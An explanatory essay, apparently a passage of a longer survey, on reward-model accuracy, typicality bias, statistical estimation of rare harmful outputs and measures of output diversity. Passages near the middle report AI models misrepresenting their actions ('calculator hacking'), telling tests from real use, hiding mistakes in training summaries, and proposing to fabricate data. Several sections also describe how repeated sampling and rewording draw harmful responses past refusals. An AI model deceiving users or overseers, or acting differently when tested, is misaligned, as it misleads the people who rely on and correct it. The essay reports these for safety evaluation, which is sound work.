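Many requests have no best answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how well automatic scores match people's ratings of responses to such requests. They took 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat, a dataset they also used to measure how similar models' outputs are. For each prompt, they sorted model responses into 15 clusters and picked one from each for variety. Twenty-five people rated each response from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs per prompt. In total, 2,296 people gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

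Over all 750 responses, six reward models' scores had an average correlation of 0.33 with people's mean ratings. The average was 0.31 for model judges (GPT-4o and Prometheus, a specialised model, each with two sets of instructions). Scores based only on the probability that 56 language models assigned to the text reached 0.36. Probability alone therefore predicted ratings at least as well as models built for the purpose. Typicality bias would produce this result, but so would a tendency for likelier text to be better.

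Jiang and colleagues report that the correlations fall for responses of similar quality and for those on which raters disagree. The size of the fall depends on how they selected the responses:

| Responses | Reward models | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 40% most similar in rating, chosen within each prompt | 0.28–0.33 | 0.21–0.24 |
| 40% most similar in rating, chosen across all prompts | 0.10–0.16 | 0.09–0.12 |
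| 60 most disputed, by the spread of ratings (entropy) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 60 most disputed, by the share of raters outside the majority | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The pairwise comparisons show a clearer pattern. The reward models' average correlation with people's preferences was 0.20 for all 500 pairs and 0.09 for the 300 that raters most often called similar. The correlation for GPT-4o's overall scores fell from 0.24 to 0.05 when the 100 pairs with the most agreement were left out.

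The reward models' correlation hardly changes in two of the rows above, so Jiang and colleagues' description of their findings as consistent across selection methods is too strong for these models. Some decline is also inevitable, because the same amount of scoring error hides more of the difference between responses when they are close in quality. A correlation based on 60 responses has a standard error of about 0.13, so the fall from 0.33 to 0.18 could be largely chance.

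The results therefore do not show whether reward models score disputed responses less accurately than others. For preference tuning, the low correlations matter more than the decline, because a small β magnifies accidental score differences as much as real ones.

### Whether favouring the familiar is a mistake

Familiar text is often better, because garbled sentences and misused terms are rarer in training data than their correct versions. A rater who picks the likelier response is therefore often picking the clearer one. Comparing equally correct answers removes only part of this effect, because they can still differ in clarity or completeness. If the clearer answer is also the likelier one, the HelpSteer regression counts a preference for it as typicality bias. Length may contribute too, because the regression did not control for it and words late in a long answer are often easier to predict.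 The true α is therefore probably smaller than the estimates.

The model would still lose variety if the raters made no mistakes. If 53.5% of people sincerely prefer the common joke and 46.5% prefer the other, a model tuned at β = 0.1 produces the other joke only 5.9% of the time. Exaggerating the majority preference in this way is easier to defend for a factual question than for a joke.

Some disagreement among raters is noise. People hurry, misread and guess, and Jiang and colleagues told raters to follow their intuition when unsure. Random errors push choices towards an even split, so they would hide typicality bias rather than create it. They also make a split of 13 to 12 hard to interpret, because it could reflect two settled tastes or 25 people guessing. Asking the same people again would help to distinguish these, since people with settled tastes are more likely to repeat their choices.

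### Choices in collecting preferences

Developers can let raters call two responses equal. Suppose 60% of raters call the two jokes equal, and 53.5% of the rest still prefer the common joke. If each tie counts as half a vote for each joke, the common joke's share falls to 51.4%. After tuning at β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are then 7 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Discarding the ties would restore the 53.5% share and cancel the benefit, so the training method has to use them, which the ordinary DPO loss does not.

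Allowing ties makes clear preferences more expensive to collect. In this example, a developer needs 2.5 times as many comparisons to get the same number of them. Raters may also choose a tie to save effort. The tie option in Infinity-Chat covered both "similar" and "hard to tell", so it doesn't distinguish raters who found the responses equally good from those who were unsure.

Keeping individual ratings instead of majority votes also avoids exaggerating small preferences. If each of 25 people has a 53.5% chance of choosing the common joke, it wins the majority vote about 64% of the time. A reward model trained on majority votes would therefore learn a reward gap between the jokes that is about four times too large. Individual ratings also distinguish a response that everyone rates 3 from one that half the raters love and half dislike.

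Collecting more ratings per item means covering fewer items. With one rating per item, the 31,250 annotations in Infinity-Chat could have covered 25 times as many responses and pairs. Even 25 ratings leave a standard error of ten percentage points on an even split. That many ratings can reveal a divided audience, but developers can detect a lean of 3.5 points only by pooling many pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did.

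Developers with access to a base model's probabilities can control for likelihood directly. They can have raters compare only responses of similar probability. This removes most of the bias, but the data then contain no direct evidence on whether an unusual response is better than a common one. Developers can also estimate α and subtract the familiarity term from the reward. This correction gives less probable text a larger bonus, and gibberish is the least probable text, so it is safe only for responses that have passed a separate quality check. It also removes whatever part of α reflects real clarity. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related method, DivPO, which keeps rare responses of high quality when selecting training data. DivPO also needs a measure of quality that does not itself favour familiar responses.

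Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models with extra training pairs in which the response that exaggerates a trait, such as flattery or padding, always loses. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change on a standard test of reward models. This works for flattery or padding because developers know which version should lose. An unusual response is neither better nor worse for being unusual, so pairs meant to correct typicality bias would have to be labelled as ties.

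## Testing whether the rare outputs are gone

The formula for the optimum can give a harmful response a probability of 3 in a trillion, but training may stop short of the optimum, and the reward model may have scored that response wrongly. Developers therefore have to measure how rare harmful responses have become in a particular model. The obvious method is to sample responses and count the harmful ones, but this works well only when the sample contains some.

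### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer samples n responses independently and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, meaning that any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

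If 10,000 samples contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows about 300 failures in a million queries. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million samples without a failure. A single failure among 10,000 samples raises the bound only from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000, so it is a weak reason to prefer a model with no failures over a model with one.

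Finding no rare outputs in a sample doesn't show how far below the bound the true rate is. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a probability is much smaller than 1/n, the observed rate in n samples is almost always zero. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would therefore look the same as one of 10⁻²⁰.

The bound also applies only to the average rate across the kind of queries tested. If one of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response and the rest have none, the average rate is one in a million, and a test that sends each request once will almost certainly find no harmful responses. Detecting the problem requires sending that one request many times.

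### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues did this with five open models that their developers had tuned for safety. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding tricks to get around refusals. They first generated one greedy response to each request, choosing the most likely token at every step. Then they drew 10,000 random responses to each request at temperature 1 and used a judge model to score them for harm.

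| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more samples per request, the number of requests that got harmful responses rose from one to 56 for Olmo-3-7B and from five to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

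The 74.0% figure is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries, not how often the model complies. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful response on each try has a 63% chance of being counted, yet someone who sends it once will almost always get a refusal. The figure matters more when someone can use a program to send the same request thousands of times, or when thousands of people ask a service similar things.

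The comparison also changes both the number of responses and how tokens are chosen. One random response per request would have been a fairer baseline than one greedy response, which is not a random draw from the output distribution. Many services use top-p sampling, which may block some of the unlikely openings that lead to harmful responses.

### What the judge's mistakes could do

The judge, a small language model trained for the task, scored each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 and above as harmful. One response to a request about forging a passport scored 0.75. It warned that forgery is illegal, then offered general steps for educational purposes. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is harmful, and the answer depends on how specific the steps were.

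Taking the worst of 10,000 responses makes the result very sensitive to false positives. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, it will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses with probability 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even if no response were harmful, an error rate of one in 51,000 would produce Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%, and one in 7,400 would produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%.

However, the judge's mistakes can't explain the whole table if they are equally common on every harmless response. Their rate could then be no higher than one in 51,000, or Olmo-3-7B's figure would be larger, and that rate would account for only about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But a judge is more likely to misread a hedged or partial answer than a flat refusal, and some models hedge more than others. People could easily check for such errors by reading the highest-scoring response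 to each of the roughly 232 requests. The judge can also miss harmful responses, which would make the true figures higher.

False positives matter even more when the aim is to measure a rate. If one response in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones, about 99% of the flagged responses are harmless. More sampling would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the judge's error rate.

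### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, yet 10,000 is too few to measure a probability of one in 10,000 accurately. At that probability, the expected number of harmful responses is one, and if exactly one appears, the 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a variant of the model that is more prone to the behaviour. Each harmful response then counts for less, in proportion to how much more often the variant produces it. If p(y) is the tested model's probability for a response, q(y) is the variant's, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

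(1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ)

On average, this equals the tested model's true probability of a harmful response, as long as the variant can produce every harmful response the tested model can.

Suppose a request has only two possible harmful responses, with these invented probabilities:

| Response | Tested model | Variant | Weight, p/q | Expected count in 500 draws | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
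| harmful A | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 | 100 | 0.04 |
| harmful B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| all harmless responses | 99.99% | 70% | not needed | 350 | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate of one in 10,000. Five hundred draws from the tested model would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. In this example, 500 draws from the variant give a standard error of about 7% of the true rate, and sampling from the tested model would take about 1.9 million draws to match that precision.

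Angell and colleagues report much smaller savings, of 10 to 20 times, though that is still enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The savings are smaller partly because real weights vary enormously, so a few heavily weighted responses can dominate the estimate. A response's weight is a product of ratios, one for each token, and a ratio of only 1.05 per token grows to about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

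The method can also miss a kind of harm that the variant rarely produces. Suppose the tested model has a third harmful response, C, with a probability of 0.01%, which brings the true rate to two in 10,000, and the variant produces C only 0.001% of the time. A test of 500 draws then has a 99.5% chance of containing no C and giving an estimate of about one in 10,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of cases, a single C adds 10/500 to the estimate, raising it to about 2%. The average over many tests is still correct, but almost every individual test gives too low a figure, and nothing in its results shows the error.

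Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against the 10,000 ordinary samples. They left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful response, so the check supports the method only for probabilities of roughly one in 10,000 and above. The method also worked for other faults, including flattery and invented facts. The reduction in samples needed was larger for rarer faults.

Because the method needs less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much a request's wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the refusals. Phi-4's estimated chance of responding harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the riskiest rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, but ordinary sampling did produce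 harmful responses sooner with the riskiest rewordings.

A low probability for one wording is therefore little evidence about another. If 24 wordings each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the rare output and the twenty-fifth has a 19% chance, a user who picks a wording at random has about a one in 130 chance of getting it. Nearly all of that risk comes from the twenty-fifth wording, which a test could easily leave out.

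### From a small test to deployment

Jones and colleagues try to predict how likely the worst untested query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They start with each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows that behaviour. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as a developer tests more queries. If it rises in a regular way, the developer can extend the trend to estimate the highest probability among a larger number of queries.

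They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries. For each of the ten highest scores, they take the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. They fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to a share of one in n, which gives the expected score of the riskiest query among n. Extreme value theory shows that the upper end of many distributions approaches one of three standard shapes. The method assumes the Gumbel shape, which is why the line is straight.

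On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A test that sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would very probably not have found the output.

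The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the riskiest query in 1,000 had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about one in 3,000, or 50 times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the fitted line more stable, but all ten come from the same small test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell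 curve to the scores of all the queries.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, which takes a single calculation. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so that probability is only a proxy for the real risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But these forecasts were easier, because sampling at that scale can't detect probabilities much below one in 500.

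The largest deployment in the experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion has to extrapolate a thousand times further than the experiments did. The extrapolation also requires deployment queries to resemble the test queries, which is doubtful when attackers change their approach in response to refusals.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response in any wording, rather than of one fixed sentence. From 30% of their reworded requests, they predicted how likely the riskiest of the rest was to exceed various thresholds, and the predictions were close. But the rest were only 2.3 times as numerous as the requests used for prediction, so this tested the estimates more than long-range forecasting.

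### Rarer events and closed models

Wu and Hilton had already described the general problem for language models, which they call low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model that always outputs its most likely token will produce a particular token when given random prompts from a fixed distribution. They tested several methods on transformers with one, two or four layers, which were small enough that they could find the true probabilities by running more than four billion prompts. The target probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

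The best methods used importance sampling over prompts, but they can fail completely if they find no prompt that produces the token. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that need no such prompt and instead extrapolate to the rare case from the model's activations on ordinary prompts. These were less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

To compare such methods, Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model doesn't have.

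Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. On the same kind of small models, the best method depended on that choice. When the loss penalised both errors about equally, their own method did best on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When it penalised underestimates much more, one of Wu and Hilton's activation methods could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but the less biased method is more useful for checking whether a new version is better than the old one.

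These methods need access to a model's internals or its exact probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from prompts and responses alone, by breaking each rare event into a chain of more common ones.

For example, the researchers estimated how often a random prompt would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens. They ran 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses exceeded 878 tokens. They then varied the prompts that had produced those long responses, keeping only variations whose responses also exceeded 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new responses exceeded 1,719 tokens. They repeated the process with that threshold, and the longest tenth exceeded 8,118 tokens. Among prompts whose responses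 exceeded 8,118 tokens, 33.5% produced at least 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The method used 3,700 responses, and ordinary sampling would have found about one response of at least 20,000 tokens in the same number.

The prompts are strings of 40 tokens drawn at random with the help of a second, small model. Most people would see them as nonsense, so the estimated rate does not apply to real users. Changing the second model sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of more than 50. The method also needs a measure that increases gradually, such as length. A yes-or-no judge gives no intermediate values, so applying the method to harmful content would require a finely graded score of how close a response is to being harmful.

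### Rates in real conversations

OpenAI has published rates of forbidden content in actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. Another model graded the responses. The table shows how many responses per 100,000 the grading model flagged in seven of the nine categories of forbidden content. The last column is a forecast for GPT-5.4.

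| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 92.1 |
| harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 |
| hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 25.1 |
| violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
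| extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

These failures are rare, but they still occur. At GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm, a tester would need about 81,000 ordinary responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Only two of the seven rates fell with every new model. This doesn't prove that the models got worse in the other five categories, because users' requests also changed and rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models.

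To forecast how often a new model will produce forbidden content, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Among forbidden-content rates that later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its forecasts of the rates themselves for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

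The largest error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. The 3/n bound does not account for such differences, however large the sample, because it applies only to the conditions tested.

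A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. This is a good reason to test on real conversations, though few people outside AI companies have access to them.

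Searching for unknown kinds of failure takes more data than checking for a known one. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 responses for new types of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that they would notice any type that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. On those assumptions, the result rules out new types more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. This bound is roughly 20/n for n responses, nearly seven times the bound for a single known failure with a perfect judge. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs in one conversation in ten million would probably not appear in one million simulated conversations. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

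Companies can also measure rare behaviour during training. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI monitored the summaries that its models write to continue long tasks. In GPT-5.6 Sol's training, 2.15% of the monitored summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour. In GPT-6 Astra's training, the figure was 0.27%, a substantial drop but still about one summary in 370. One agent that could not find some historical data proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked.

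### Why training leaves a remnant

Reinforcement learning scores only the responses that the model generates. It therefore corrects fewer bad responses as they become rarer (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*).

Suppose each of 20,000 training prompts has one harmful response with a probability of one in 100,000. If the model generates 16 responses to each prompt on each of four passes through the data, it produces 1.28 million responses, of which about 13 will be harmful. For more than 99.9% of the prompts, the harmful response never appears, so the reward model never scores it.

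Even with unlimited sampling, the harmful response's probability would fall more and more slowly. If the model has a separate score for each response and all the other responses get the same reward, the probability falls at a rate proportional to its square. Going from 1% to 0.1% then takes ten times as long as going from 10% to 1%, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before.

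Real models don't score each response separately, so a correction to one response can carry over to similar ones. A model that learns to refuse one request for a poison recipe will usually refuse others. This is probably why tuned models are as safe as they are, but training may still miss a harmful response unlike any it has corrected.

Zhao and colleagues showed the slowdown in a very small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to avoid toxic continuations of "This man is a". They limited each continuation to two tokens so they could calculate the total probability of a list of bad words exactly. Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced that probability, but then made little further progress.

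### Searching for bad outputs during training

The proposed remedy, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the main model's low-reward responses. As in importance sampling, the second model produces these responses far more often than the main model would. Training then combines ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own responses with an update that directly lowers the main model's probability of the low-reward responses the second model found. A setting, α, controls the strength of this second update.

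The search is designed to produce each response y in proportion to p(y) · exp(−c · R(y)), where p(y) is the main model's current probability of giving that response, R(y) is its reward, and c controls how strongly the search favours low rewards. It therefore concentrates on bad responses that the model is still relatively likely to give. In the earlier four-response example, the harmful response has a probability of 0.1% under the main model, but with c = 5 it makes up 83% of what the search is designed to produce.

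The next table shows the effect of one update of each kind on that example. The calculation assumes that each of the four responses has a separate score, uses a step size of 1, and leaves out the KL penalty.

| Response | Before | After an ordinary update | After a RePULSe update alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| common, good | 70% | 72.2% | 80.3% |
| unusual, good | 20% | 18.8% | 14.0% |
| poor | 9.9% | 8.9% | 5.7% |
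| harmful | 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.026% |

The ordinary update hardly changes the probability of the harmful response, while the RePULSe update reduces it by about three quarters. But the unusual good response also loses 30% of its probability, because of the same squeezing effect as in DPO. The sizes of these changes depend on the invented numbers.

In the experiment with DistilGPT2, RePULSe kept reducing the probability of bad words after the standard methods had levelled off, with almost no difference in average reward. Zhao and colleagues then tried two chat models, with 135 million and about one billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. In these models, reducing bad responses lowered average performance somewhat, measured as reward minus the KL penalty. When bad responses were rare, RePULSe had better average performance than the alternatives at the same rate of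 bad responses. One alternative penalised low rewards more heavily. Another took bad responses from the main model's own samples, so it had fewer to train on as training progressed.

Each RePULSe step takes about twice as much computation as a step of the standard methods, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates. RePULSe still did better when the KL penalty was strong enough for training to have nearly finished, but it fell far behind with weaker penalties. The researchers expect bad responses to be harder to find in a model that starts out with very few of them, the case that matters most for a well-tuned commercial model.

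The experiments don't show what happens to one-in-a-million failures. For the larger model, each configuration had about 50,000 test responses across five training runs, so even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about one in 17,000. The responses were at most 100 tokens long.

The results also depend on the reward model, which was used both to guide training and to classify test responses as bad. If it gives a harmful response a good score, the search is not steered towards that response, and the test does not count it as a failure. Testing with a different judge, or having people read a sample of the responses that passed, could reveal such mistakes.

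## Measuring how much variety was lost

Tests for harmful outputs do not show whether a model's acceptable responses have become too alike, and one measure of variety can rise while another falls. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by generating 16 responses to each prompt. On story prompts, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a version tuned for reasoning, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

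### Distinct word sequences

The simplest measures count the distinct sequences of one, two or more consecutive words in a set of responses and divide by the total number of sequences. Responses that keep reusing the same phrases score low. Longer texts repeat more phrases, so Karouzos and colleagues used a version that divides instead by the number of distinct sequences expected from random draws.

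These measures don't capture meaning, so they should be paired with one that does. "Time is a river" and "Hours slip past like a stream" count as entirely different because they share no pair of consecutive words, although they use the same image. "The treaty was a success" and "The treaty was a failure" share three of their four word pairs but mean opposite things. Repetition within a response also lowers a base model's score, so part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.80 may reflect better, less repetitive writing.

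### Average distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The most common measure of semantic diversity averages this similarity over all pairs of responses and subtracts the result from 1.

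Average similarity doesn't show how the responses are distributed. Suppose two responses with the same idea have a similarity of 0.9, and two with different ideas have a similarity of 0.7. If 90% of a model's responses share one idea and the rest are split equally among ten others, the average similarity is about 0.86. A second model that always gives the same idea, in slightly more varied wording, could also average 0.86, even though it never offers an alternative.

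Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, and how far apart the topics were. The average distance between embeddings ranked the collections less accurately than several alternatives, and they advise against using it. They recommend a measure based on a graph of the embeddings, with the Vendi score as second choice. No measure responded to only one of the three kinds of variety, so a lower score doesn't show which kind declined.

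Average distance tracked the number of topics poorly with two embedding models but reasonably well with a third. The rankings may also change when the collection is 16 or 50 answers to one prompt rather than 10,000 sentences on dozens of topics.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure that gives an effective number of responses, meaning the number of completely dissimilar responses that would show the same variety. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all n responses. Dividing the table by n and finding its eigenvalues gives a set of numbers, λ, that add up to one. The score is

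exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

It is 1 if all the responses are identical and n if none resembles another.

With cosine similarity, the score is usually much lower than the number of ideas a reader would count. Two responses with a similarity of 0.7 give eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, and a score of about 1.5. Sixteen responses with 16 different ideas would score only 3.9 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7.

Karouzos and colleagues report that the average score across their tasks fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final tuned models. The drop is good evidence of a large loss because they used the same embedding model and number of responses throughout, but a score of 3.4 does not mean that the base model had only three or four ideas.

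### Contradiction between responses

A natural language inference model predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When applied to pairs of responses, it detects differences such as the one between the two sentences about the treaty. It is less useful for poems or stories, which can differ greatly without contradicting each other.

Contradictions between responses are also hard to interpret. On prompts about contested topics, the semantic diversity of Karouzos and colleagues' reasoning model fell by 78%, but its responses still contradicted one another more than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected several points of view or incoherence.

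In mathematics, error is the more likely explanation. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, its contradiction score on school problems rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while its accuracy fell and the variety of meaning stayed the same. They concluded that the model was producing a wider range of wrong answers.

### Collision probability

Collision probability is the chance that two independently drawn responses to the same prompt are identical. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all the responses, and dividing 1 by it gives another effective number of responses.

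Suppose a question has four acceptable answers, which a model gives 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the time. Two answers match with probability

0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.375

so the effective number is 1/0.375, or about 2.7. If tuning changes the shares to 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the collision probability rises to 0.941 and the effective number falls to about 1.06. All four answers remain possible, but most users will only ever see one.

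The Vendi formula can also use these shares directly. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that when different answers count as completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues are equal to the answers' shares. The two effective numbers then differ only in how much weight they give to rare answers:

| Shares of the answers | Effective number, from collisions | Effective number, from the Vendi formula |
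|---|---|---|
| 55%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 2.67 | 3.21 |
| 97%, and three answers at 1% | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| 97%, and one answer at 3% | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 97%, and 300 answers at 0.01% | 1.06 | 1.36 |

Collision probability squares each answer's share, which makes small shares negligible, so it barely distinguishes a model with one rare alternative answer from a model with 300. The Vendi formula is more sensitive to rare answers, but neither measures whether those answers are good.

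Long responses almost never match word for word. One solution is to group them by idea and count two responses from the same group as a match, but the result then depends on the grouping. Another is to replace exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1. With cosine similarity, the collision probability becomes the average similarity again, with the same weaknesses. If different ideas have a similarity of 0.7, the effective number can't exceed about 1.4, however many ideas there are.

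Collision probability is most useful for comparing a model with people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides the model's collision probability by that of human responses to the same prompt. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. On survey questions, three of the four small models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did.

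### The Artificial Hivemind measurements

Jiang and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that models' responses are too alike. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, compared with between 0.1 and 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests.

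Models from different companies also gave similar responses. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising".

Jiang and colleagues called this pattern the Artificial Hivemind. For their main illustration, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reduced the embeddings of the 1,250 responses to two dimensions, plotted them, and described a large cluster in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

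### One dominant image and many rare ones

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time experiment in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 15 newer models and 50 responses from each. A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings captured only 25–41% of their variation, so it could easily make distinct responses look alike. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Fable 5, read each response and record what it compared time to.

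A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The next most common images were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), followed by many rare ones. The percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 responses offered several metaphors. Of the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% used a river, and the Vendi formula gave an effective number of 1.86 images.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in the responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of their models. A river appeared in 90.2% of these responses and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but correcting it does not make the models look more varied, because two equally common images would give an effective number of 2, which is higher than 1.86.

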